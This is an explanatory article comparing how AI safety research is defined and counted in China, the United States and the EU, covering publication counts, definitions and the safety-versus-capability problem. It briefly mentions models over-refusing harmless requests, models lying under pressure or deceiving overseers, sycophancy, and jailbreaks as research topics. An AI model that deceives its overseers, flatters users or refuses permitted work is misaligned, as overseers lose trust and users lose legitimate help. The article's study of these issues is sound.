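# Comparing AI safety research in China, the United States and the European Union

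## What a gap in AI safety research could mean

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing harm or acting against their developers' intentions. It includes tests of how a model responds to malicious inputs and methods for training a model to do what its developers want. Universities, companies and government bodies in China, the United States and the European Union do this research, and analysts often say that one of the three leads or lags the others.

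*The state of global AI safety research*, published in April 2024 by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made this comparison popular. ETO estimated that only about 2% of the world's AI research concerned safety, and that American universities and companies led the field, with authors on 40% of the safety articles, compared with 12% for China. The estimate was based on about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022.

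The 2% is an average over six years, during which safety's share rose. ETO's companion article, *The state of global AI research*, reports that the number of AI articles grew 121% between 2017 and 2022, while the number of safety articles grew 315%. This implies that safety's yearly share nearly doubled (4.15 ÷ 2.21 ≈ 1.9). A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* repeated the count for 2018 to 2023 and found about 45,000 safety articles, again about 2% of the total.

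### How readers took the 2% figure

ETO gave the study first to the news site Semafor, which reported that safety made up 5% of 172,621 American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones. Semafor gave the period as 2017 to 2021, a year shorter than ETO's. It also reported that ETO's definition of safety was broad, covering biased systems as well as threats to human survival, and that companies keep much of their work private. OpenAI was not among the major contributors, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that more and more of the company was thinking about safety.

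Semafor also pointed out that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer advocates AI safety. Such a funder might welcome a low count of safety research, which is a reason to check the method. But ETO's broad definition, at least, weakens that suspicion because it raises the count.

Readers drew opposite conclusions from the number. Semafor's writer wanted more public money for AI research but thought 30,000 papers sounded like a lot for such a young technology. He asked how many papers anyone had written on car safety before the Model T. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) took the figure as a sign of neglect and described China as "lagging behind". ETO had been more careful about China because its count omits articles published only in Chinese.

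Others had published similarly low estimates before ETO did. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, estimated that safety made up 1–3% of AI publications and used the figure to argue that the field had to change direction. *AI safety* (2020) charted twenty years of papers by subfield and found that interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, accounted for most of the growth. ETO added a much larger collection of articles and a ranking of countries that journalists could quote.

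### Who makes the comparisons, and who uses them

ETO updates its count in the Research Almanac, a public dashboard. After the latest update, described in ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the data cover 2019–2024.

The main source on the Chinese side is Concordia AI, which Kwan Yee Ng described in the talk *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise for AI safety and governance. Concordia AI counts only frontier AI safety research, meaning work on severe risks from the most advanced general-purpose models, which is a narrower category than ETO's. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers of this kind a month over the previous half-year, or about 180 a year. ETO's 12% share for China works out to an average of about 600 articles a year between 2017 and 2022. The periods differ, but the definitions differ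 far more, so comparing Concordia AI's Chinese figure with ETO's American one would show an enormous gap that came mostly from the mismatch. In July 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report with a companion website.

Independent researchers have also counted safety papers, mostly in the proceedings of leading conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. *Brainrot* (2026) counted more than 2,000 in 2025, about 12% of papers at top AI venues. The two shares for 2025 differ by a factor of almost two, though they measure roughly the same thing. Both are well above ETO's 2%, which covers earlier years and a far wider range of publications.

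Unlike these two conference figures, *Whose fairness?* (2026) ranks countries, though it covers the neighbouring field of AI bias. It found that 48.7% of the papers had a first author working in the United States. ETO counts research on unwanted bias as safety research, but Concordia AI's frontier category would exclude most of it.

According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), research institutions, governments and funding bodies use publication counts to measure output and to guide policy and funding. The press also uses them. CSET's *Inside the AI research boom* (2024) notes that Axios used ETO's data in May 2024 to report that China now published more than the United States in over half of the main branches of AI.

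### The basic terms

Most of these studies are bibliometric, meaning they measure research by counting publications, authors and citations. The counts come from a corpus, which is the collection of papers gathered for the study. ETO's corpus contains over 280 million scholarly articles from five platforms, according to its *Documentation*, but the Almanac uses only those with an English title or abstract. A conference study has a corpus of perhaps tens of thousands of papers, all of which have passed peer review at a handful of venues.

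Analysts assign a paper to a country by its authors' affiliations, the institutions that the authors list on the paper. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac gives the example of an imaginary Professor Smith. Her papers count for the United States while she works at the University of Texas and for Japan after she moves to the University of Tokyo, even if she grew up in Chicago. Papers by a Chinese citizen at a laboratory in California likewise count as American. ETO's first article referred less precisely to "American authors", which the update changed to "authors from American organizations".

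The word "Europe" can also mislead. ETO's summaries give a share for European authors, but the EU has 27 member states and has not included the United Kingdom since 2020.

Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. An example is a paper that introduces a more efficient way to train a model. ETO would probably not count that paper as safety research, even though a more accurate model may also be more dependable. Many papers serve both purposes, so deciding which ones count as safety research is one of the harder choices in any count.

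### Five quantities under one name

Even with these terms defined, "gap" can refer to several quantities. ETO's documentation warns against using the Almanac alone to decide which countries are "ahead" or "behind", because published research is only one part of what a country does with a technology.

The simplest measure is the number of safety papers a country's institutions publish. It roughly indicates how much they contribute to the world's published safety research, and large countries tend to score well on it simply because they are large.

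Safety's share of a country's AI research is the number of its safety papers divided by the number of all its AI papers. This share comes closer to measuring priorities than a plain count of safety papers does. The two measures can differ considerably, as an example with two hypothetical countries shows.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers in a year | 1,000 | 200 |
| Safety papers | 30 | 20 |
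| Safety's share | 3% | 10% |

Country A leads Country B by ten safety papers, but safety's share of its AI papers is seven percentage points lower. Country B would need ten more safety papers to match Country A's count. To match Country B's share, Country A would need 70 of its other AI papers to be about safety instead. The share can also fall without any cut in safety work. If Country A's universities published 30 safety papers again the next year, but 1,000 more papers on image recognition, the share would drop to about 1.5%.

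ETO's data show the United States ahead of China in both the number of AI safety papers and the share of its AI research devoted to safety. Over 2017–2022, the American lead was a little over three to one in papers and, by Semafor's rounded percentages, about five to one in share. The lead is larger in share because Chinese institutions publish more AI research overall. ETO found Chinese authors on 25% of all AI articles in those years and American authors on 18%. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports a much wider gap for 2025, with China at 35.91% and the United States at 12.01%. China's low safety share therefore reflects both its smaller number of safety papers and its larger volume of other AI research.

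A third kind of gap is in influence, which analysts usually measure by citations. Countries can rank differently by citations than by number of articles. In ETO's figures for AI research as a whole, China publishes the most articles, but the United States leads China by 36% to 31% among top-cited articles, the 10% with the most citations in each publication year. Citations show which papers other researchers noticed, but a heavily cited method may still fail in practice.

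ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent safety work in China has "basically no money" and offers few careers outside a small number of posts and PhD places. The article estimates Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250–600 million a year, a wide range that suggests how uncertain the estimate is. Philanthropy is also a poor basis for comparing the two systems, because the largest Chinese safety institutions are state bodies or have state backing. Their safety work draws on budgets that also pay for much else.

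A gap in funding also does not necessarily change in step with a gap in published papers. In its latest edition, ETO reports that the number of Chinese safety articles grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American ones. ChinaTalk also describes technical safety research in China as growing despite the lack of independent funding.

The last quantity is the use of safety findings in deployed systems, which matters most to anyone who might be harmed and is the hardest to measure. In one recent attempt, SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies from 2021 onwards. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch. These figures measure disclosure. The companies may have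 run tests without publishing the results, and a developer can apply a safety technique without publishing a test of it. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% cannot be used to measure a gap between the countries.

The use of safety research in a country can differ from the other four quantities because published findings cross borders. A developer in Hangzhou can apply a method from a paper written in Pittsburgh, and a country that publishes little safety research may in principle run fairly safe systems by using research from elsewhere. Universities can also publish a great deal of safety research that local companies ignore.

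### The order of work

Quantifying one of these gaps requires a series of choices, and an error in an early choice carries through to all the later ones. Researchers need to define safety research and separate it from capability work before they choose a corpus, search it for safety papers and assign those papers to countries. Citations and venues can then help them weigh the papers. Institutes, staff, funding and unpublished company work need other sources, because a corpus of papers contains at best traces of them.

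The right policy response to a research gap depends on its cause. More grants for papers might help a government that is short of trained researchers but do very little for one whose companies do not apply published research.

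## Deciding what counts as AI safety research

AI safety research has no agreed definition. ETO points out that the field has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the main research repositories, so anyone counting safety papers first has to decide what counts. ETO and Concordia AI used very different definitions. A 2026 online study of three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, used a third. This study is separate from *Whose Safety?* and *Brainrot*.

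### ETO's broad definition

The definition ETO uses covers work "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" and do so "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". It specifies real-world conditions because a system that does well in the laboratory may meet different data, or malicious users, once people rely on it.

Several of these words have a precise meaning. "Focused on" means that safety must be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article does not qualify. The link to safety must also be direct. An article arguing that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory for AI developers probably does not qualify, but a method for making an AI system follow utilitarian values probably does. Developers often leave their "intended functions" unstated, so ETO assumes they do not want anything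 a reasonable outsider would condemn, such as a car that kills people. "Side effects" covers only direct effects, so an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments would not count.

The list of topics that ordinarily qualify is long:

- robustness, meaning whether a system still works on noisy, unfamiliar or hostile inputs
- explainability
- alignment with human values and intentions
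- unwanted bias
- monitoring and control
- testing in the settings where people will use the system
- human-computer interaction, and the training of users and developers

ETO usually leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas, and philosophical arguments about what fairness is. It also leaves out research that uses AI to address problems that exist without AI, such as crime or network intrusions, and studies of AI research itself, such as ETO's own count of safety papers.

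Public policy research is hard to classify. ETO includes some interventions related to AI governance but considers public policy research "less likely" to qualify, because it mostly concerns the incentives of developers. ETO would probably count a paper on how a hospital should supervise its diagnostic software, but not one on which law would make hospitals supervise it.

ETO calls its definition "broad by design" and warns that readers with a more specific idea of safety may have a different body of work in mind. CSET, ETO's parent centre, had earlier used a shorter definition in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), which described the field as "research to identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems". A study of how well doctors understand a model's explanations fits ETO's definition more easily than CSET's.

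### Concordia AI's frontier category

Concordia AI set out its inclusion rules in the spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*. It adopted the scope of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which covered highly capable general-purpose models and narrower systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. At the time, Concordia AI counted GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models, but not GPT-3. It classed AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a low-risk narrow system.

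Concordia AI counted a paper or preprint if it studied a frontier model and Chinese authors had contributed substantially to it. It sorted the qualifying papers into alignment, robustness, "systemic safety" and monitoring. Systemic safety includes scientific misuse, cyberattacks, watermarking and deepfake detection, while monitoring includes interpretability and tests for hazardous abilities. Concordia AI acknowledges that its rule excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, which it accepted in order to have a clearly defined dataset. This partly explains why interpretability made up such a small part of its total, since much of that work uses smaller models.

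Concordia AI also separates safety from security. It excludes research on protecting model weights from hackers, the data security of models and the physical security of AI facilities, along with autonomous weapons. It includes research on adversarial attacks on frontier models, although these are also a security problem.

A frontier category is also hard to apply over time because the frontier moves. Developers have since released far stronger models than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so a 2024 paper on either might fail the same test today. Researchers who count papers over several years therefore have to state whether the threshold stayed fixed or rose as models improved.

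### Four classes for conference papers

The 2026 conference study used a language model to place each paper in one of four classes:

1. AI safety, limited to frontier systems and misalignment
2. truthfulness, reliability and explainability
3. ethics and fairness
4. general capabilities

Only papers in class 1 count as safety research. Much of what ETO includes therefore falls into classes 2 and 3.

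The difference between class 1 and class 2 can be small. Interpretability is the largest topic in the study's safety class, but explainability belongs to the other class. Researchers tend to use "interpretability" for work on a model's internal workings and "explainability" for accounts that a user can follow, but many use the words interchangeably. The study describes such boundaries as fuzzy and publishes the language model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check it.

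The study's safety class is smaller than ETO's but not a subset of it, because it includes policy, forecasting and the welfare of AI systems, and ETO would probably reject many papers on those subjects. Subtracting the narrower count from the broader one would therefore not give the number of papers on fairness, robustness and the rest.

### Five papers under three definitions

The table applies the definitions to five imaginary papers. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from a definition's general wording. The other verdicts follow from a topic or rule that the definition states outright.

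| Paper | ETO | Concordia AI | Four-class study |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit of a bank's credit-scoring model for racial bias | Yes | No | No |
| A defence against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a large chatbot into breaking its rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A test of whether a self-driving car's vision system sees pedestrians in fog | Yes | No | Probably not* |
| A filter that stops a chatbot from producing banned political content | Probably* | Probably not* | Unclear* |
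| A test of whether a large language model deceives its overseers | Yes* | Yes* | Yes |

All three definitions include the jailbreak defence and the deception test, but only ETO's includes the audit and the driving test. Concordia AI's definition excludes both because the credit-scoring model and the vision system are too small and specialised. The four-class study has a separate class for fairness and another that seems to fit the driving test.

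The political filter is the hardest to classify. ETO's definition depends on what the developer intends, and a company that must keep certain statements out of its chatbot's answers intends the filter to work. But ETO also assumes, unless there is evidence otherwise, that developers do not intend what a reasonable outsider would condemn, and outsiders disagree about censorship. ETO would probably exclude the same filter if it screened posts written by people, because the problem would exist without AI.

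Concordia AI contrasts "content security" with frontier safety, which suggests that it would exclude the filter. Yet it lists FLAMES as a notable safety paper. FLAMES is a benchmark from the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory that tests models for both harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. The language model in the four-class study classified papers from their titles and abstracts alone, so it might well put a paper on the filter in the safety class if the abstract described the filter as a safeguard against harmful output and didn't mention politics.

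### Anquan and content control

The filter is a hard case partly because the everyday Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, writes "safety/security" where the context does not show which is meant. When CSET translated a draft Chinese standard for generative AI, it wrote "safety" in most places, even though the Chinese drafters had supplied the English title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. CSET made the same choice in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), its translation of the final standard, which took effect in November 2025.

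The standard covers things that few American or European researchers would call safety, so a better translation would not settle the matter. In July 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, reported that the standard requires developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats the democratisation of Taiwan as a threat to national unity. Colville concluded that Western researchers had overestimated how far Chinese views of AI safety were converging with their own.

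Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher whom Colville criticised, agrees about the history. In an earlier interview with the China Media Project, he said the Communist Party had mostly used "safety" to mean ideological security, political stability and content control, but he thought official usage had recently moved closer to the Western one. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found both meanings in a framework released in September 2025, which combined the usual focus on "information content" with growing concern about loss of control over AI. The two accounts are compatible if officials have added new risks to the category without removing the old ones.

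Tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, are an example of such a mixed category. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, the tests cover gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". They also check whether a model makes "appeals for rights", which may reflect concern about loss of control.

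In November 2025, CAICT published a report on AI safety, which Concordia AI summarised in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. CAICT noted that foreign evaluations tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. It gave loss of control a medium-low priority because it judged that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term.

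Other CAICT work broadens the category further. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of Chinese translations, reports that CAICT and the company Ant Group examined the reasoning DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before answering. They found sensitive categories in 6% of cases and called this a "new type of content security risk". One of the five categories in CAICT's 2026 evaluations is "AI-empowered" safety and security, which includes tests of how well AI agents automate security work. ETO ordinarily excludes such uses of AI. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes a report that covers jailbreaks, value alignment failures, hallucination and the "pollution" of public information together.

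What counts as AI safety in China is still changing, so a definition taken from Chinese policy needs a date. China's first national AI security standards covered only current harms, according to the AI Safety in China newsletter. The newsletter also reported that in March 2026 Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for anticipating frontier risks. He was speaking at the first meeting of a group that he chairs, with a vice-chair from CAICT. By September, Concordia AI was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

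### Trustworthy AI in Europe

EU institutions usually speak of "trustworthy AI". An expert group set up by the European Commission gave the term its best-known definition in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Only one of the guidelines' seven requirements is "technical robustness and safety". The others are human oversight, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

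The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, also aims at trustworthy AI. It protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places strict rules on others, such as hiring and marking exams. A paper on whether hiring software respects applicants' privacy would be well within the European category. ETO would probably exclude the paper if privacy were its only subject, and Concordia AI would exclude it unless the software used a frontier model.

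In *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) searched for research on the governance of the uses that the Act bans or classes as high-risk. Education was the largest field, with 186 papers, followed by systems that manipulate people's choices, with 86. Most safety researchers would not expect education to come first. Sorting papers by use also leaves no obvious place for research on general-purpose models themselves, although the Act has a separate chapter on them.

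### Which countries each definition favours

The choice of definition can reverse a ranking. Suppose researchers in Country A publish 30 papers on jailbreaks and deception and 30 on fairness and self-driving cars, while those in Country B publish 20 and 60, respectively. Country B leads by 80 papers to 60 under ETO's definition, but Country A leads by 30 to 20 under either of the narrower ones.

The evidence for real countries is much thinner. ETO's inclusion of bias research probably raises the United States' share. American institutions had a larger share of the bias papers in *Whose fairness?*, which looked only at first authors, than of ETO's safety articles, where authors in any position count. The two studies cover different years and publications, so the comparison suggests the direction of the effect but says little about its size. ETO's inclusion of robustness may raise China's share,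 since computer vision is a large field there, but showing this would require a breakdown of ETO's count by topic and country.

Concordia AI says its rule omits many relevant papers, so the rule lowers the Chinese total. It doesn't directly show a gap between countries, because Concordia AI applied it only to Chinese work. If applied everywhere, a frontier rule would probably favour the United States, which has many of the leading developers, and disadvantage the EU, which has few. This is a guess, and it is weakened by the fact that researchers can study other countries' models. For example, one paper in *The State of AI Safety in China* came from researchers at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI, who tested attacks on two American systems, Bard and GPT-4V.

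The four-class study gives no figures by country. Excluding fairness from its safety class should make the United States look weaker, but the class includes topics such as scheming and AI control, on which American and British groups did much of the early work. The net effect on the comparison is unknown.

A definition modelled on CAICT's would almost certainly favour China. Public chatbots there have to pass the regulator's content tests before launch, so Chinese developers have a reason to work on political filters, while their American and European competitors mostly do not. The number of papers this would add is unknown. A definition based on "trustworthy AI" would probably favour the EU, because European researchers have an incentive to use EU institutions' terms for their work. This is the least certain of these judgements, since American and Chinese researchers also publish on privacy,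 transparency and fairness, often using other terms.

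## Separating safety work from capability work

A paper can fit a definition of safety research and still make AI systems more capable. This is common in some of the largest areas of safety research, so a count of safety papers depends heavily on how the analyst classifies work that serves both purposes.

### Four kinds of work with both uses

In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. This can teach a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes, or to do what a user meant instead of what they literally typed. It also makes the chatbot a better product, because people prefer answers that are correct and well written. Supporters of calling this safety work distinguish what a model can do from its "aimability", meaning how readily people can direct it towards a goal. Critics reply that raters reward competence,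 so training a model on their preferences partly makes it smarter. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out both arguments and treats them as unreliable until someone measures the effect. The title refers to passing off capability improvements as progress on safety.

Human feedback is closely related to reward learning, in which a model learns what its objective should be as well as how to meet it. CSET included reward learning in its 2022 study of safety research. In its summary of that study, however, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that the category fits the "AI safety" label less neatly than others and includes some robotics work.

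Interpretability can show overseers that a model reached a correct answer for a bad reason. It can also help engineers build a better model by showing them why the current one fails. The most cited paper in CSET's interpretability collection, Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), introduced a way to see what happens inside image-recognition networks and used it to design a more accurate one. CSET found it much harder to decide what counted as interpretability than what counted as robustness. One unclear case was a group of papers on language models, some of which studied how the models represent language and some of which looked for better ways to build them.

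Robustness research often serves both safety and capability, since a self-driving car that cannot see in fog is both dangerous and hard to sell. Defences against jailbreaks, however, do little to improve a chatbot's performance on ordinary tasks and may even worsen it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that models better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

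An evaluation doesn't change a model by itself, but developers often train models to score well on it. GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level science questions intended partly for experiments in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the same questions to measure how much models know.

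### Four places to draw the line

Suppose a paper uses human ratings to make a chatbot follow instructions more closely. An analyst could decide whether it is safety research by looking at its topic, its authors' stated aim, its measured effect, or whether a company would have done the work anyway.

ETO's definition lists alignment with human intentions, so sorting by topic would include the paper. The advantage of this method is that analysts can apply the same list consistently to thousands of titles and abstracts. Its typical error is to include or exclude a whole subject, which can let in capability papers about alignment. ETO excludes most general work on accuracy and efficiency. It also reduces this error by treating a paper as less likely to qualify if it relies mainly on benchmark gains to show its value.

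Two papers on the same subject can be classified differently if their stated aims differ. For example, CSET left out a group of papers on "disentanglement", which trains models to represent the world more clearly, because researchers often pursue it for reasons other than interpretability. But stated aims can be misleading, and Ren and colleagues describe researchers who present capability work as safety work to appeal to funders, and companies that do so for their public image. They also say that readers tend to accept work from well-known safety teams as safety research by default. Safety work can also be overlooked, since an engineer who makes a diagnostic model more dependable in unfamiliar hospitals may never use the word "safety". This is a particular problem when comparing countries, because a European author may write "trustworthy" where an American would write "safe".

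Under a test of measured effect, a paper counts as safety work if its method improves safety more than it improves general performance. The result doesn't depend on how the paper is worded, but it can change with the models and the scoring method. The test also requires a good measure of safety, so it can't classify most theoretical papers.

The remaining test is whether a company would have done the work even if it had no concern for safety. The imaginary paper probably fails this test, since every company that sells a chatbot wants it to follow instructions. The test suits a funder who wants to pay only for research that would not otherwise happen. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by Ren and colleagues about their study, comes close to this test by arguing that safety researchers could leave properties that improve with capability to capability researchers.

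Nobody can observe what a company would have done, so this test relies on guesswork. It also excludes valuable safety work just because it is profitable, and it can classify the same paper differently in different countries. Chinese developers, for example, would build political filters anyway, but most American ones would not. None of the counts described so far uses this test.

### How Ren and colleagues measured the effect

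Ren and colleagues applied the measured-effect test to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks on which researchers compare models. Ren and colleagues published the study at NeurIPS in 2024, and their main results cover 26 chat models of that period, including Llama 3 and Mixtral. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect every model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
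2. Combine the 12 scores into one. A model's capability score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where each z is a rescaled score and each w is a weight. A standard technique, principal component analysis, chooses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible.
3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always means a safer model.
4. Compare the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are exactly reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated.

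Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. On a benchmark with such a high correlation, almost any improvement in a model would raise its "safety" score.

The single capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low, while the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. The table gives some of the safety benchmark results.

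| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in oversight experiments | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between two models' answers | 0.62 |
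| CrowS-Pairs | Avoidance of social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG | Resistance to computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues also compared the safety scores with the amount of computation used to train each model and found similar results. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks with strongly negative correlations at the bottom of the table, so a developer could not cite those benchmarks to pass off a more capable model as safer.

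Whether a safety subject looked separate from capability could depend on the metric researchers used. Calibration is one example. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the square of that calibration error plus the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's actual accuracy at each level of confidence. The second term shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so a more accurate model gets a better Brier score even if its calibration hasn't improved.

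In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a reader objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the correlations might reflect the history of model releases more than the benchmarks. The reader added that researchers could lower a correlation by picking models with extra safety training. A co-author agreed that the figures depend on the choice of models and do not show a causal link, but defended them as a starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models improve. The results can reasonably be used that way, but they are not enough to classify a whole subject permanently. The post notes that TruthfulQA had been less correlated with scale among weaker models.

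### Later tests of the result

Desai and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Their results partly confirm the earlier ones. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same subject, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

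A bias benchmark can end up measuring reasoning. In BBQ, a widely used test, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The correct response is that the question can't be answered from the information given. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Wang and colleagues found that both the scoring method and the choice of models could change how strongly a safety benchmark correlated with capability. They studied R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Scores that gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 across 20 models, down from 0.85 across the first nine they tested. Ren and colleagues' sample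 of 26 chat models is not much larger, so the smaller differences they found between benchmarks deserve little weight.

A benchmark can have a low correlation with capability and still measure safety poorly. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that many of the benchmarks that passed their test had very low correlations with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. These "safety" benchmarks therefore measure several different properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found widespread weaknesses in their design and in how they relate to real risks.

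Researchers have since built tests that separate the two qualities better. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models lie under pressure separately from whether their beliefs are correct, and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. It took its capability scores from user votes on LMArena, although Ren and colleagues had examined the same platform, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark.

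The test rates benchmarks, so it doesn't give an analyst a ready-made way to sort papers. A new method that raises the TruthfulQA score of the same underlying model may be a real safety gain, even though TruthfulQA fails the test. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks. An analyst could still use the correlations to flag papers for closer reading when their only evidence of safety is a higher score on a benchmark that tracks capability.

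### How much the rule changes the count

The four-class conference study from 2026 sorted its 2,328 safety papers into 17 subjects, and the six largest contain almost nine-tenths of the papers.

| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | 286 | 12.3% |
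| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Eleven smaller subjects | 267 | 11.5% |

Excluding alignment training removes about a fifth of the safety papers and lowers safety's share of all accepted papers from 4.2% to about 3.4%. Also excluding scalable oversight, as a strict reading of Ren and colleagues' results might suggest, removes 27% in total. Excluding interpretability and alignment training instead, on the grounds that both often improve performance, would leave 1,214 papers, or just over half.

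The effect of excluding interpretability also depends on the year. *Whose Safety?* found that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Excluding interpretability would therefore remove over half of the papers in 2020 but about a third in 2025, making safety research appear to grow faster. The conference study instead found that adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022 and that interpretability overtook it in 2023. Both studies found few safety papers in the early years, so small differences in classification could account for much of the disagreement.

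The exclusions can distort a comparison between countries if they affect one country more than another. The next table shows two invented countries with different mixes of subjects.

| | Country C | Country D | Ratio of C to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 45 | 8 | |
| Alignment training | 10 | 40 | |
| Robustness and red-teaming | 30 | 24 | |
| Other safety subjects | 15 | 8 | |
| **All safety papers** | **100** | **80** | **1.25** |
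| Without alignment training | 90 | 40 | 2.25 |
| Without interpretability | 55 | 72 | 0.76 |
| Without either | 45 | 32 | 1.41 |

Country C's lead grows from 25% to 125% if the analyst excludes alignment training, but Country D takes the lead if the analyst excludes interpretability instead. The papers are the same in every row. The new ratio equals the old one multiplied by (1 − c) ÷ (1 − d), where c and d are the shares of Country C's and Country D's safety papers that the rule removes. Excluding alignment training gives 1.25 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 2.25. If the rule removed the same share from both countries, the ratio would stay at 1.25.

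### Whether the real mixes differ

The best evidence that the subjects differ between China, the United States and the EU comes from CSET's 2022 study. CSET's researchers took a map of scientific literature that groups papers by citation links, searched it for terms related to safety and checked the results by hand. They kept eight groups with 15,197 papers in total.

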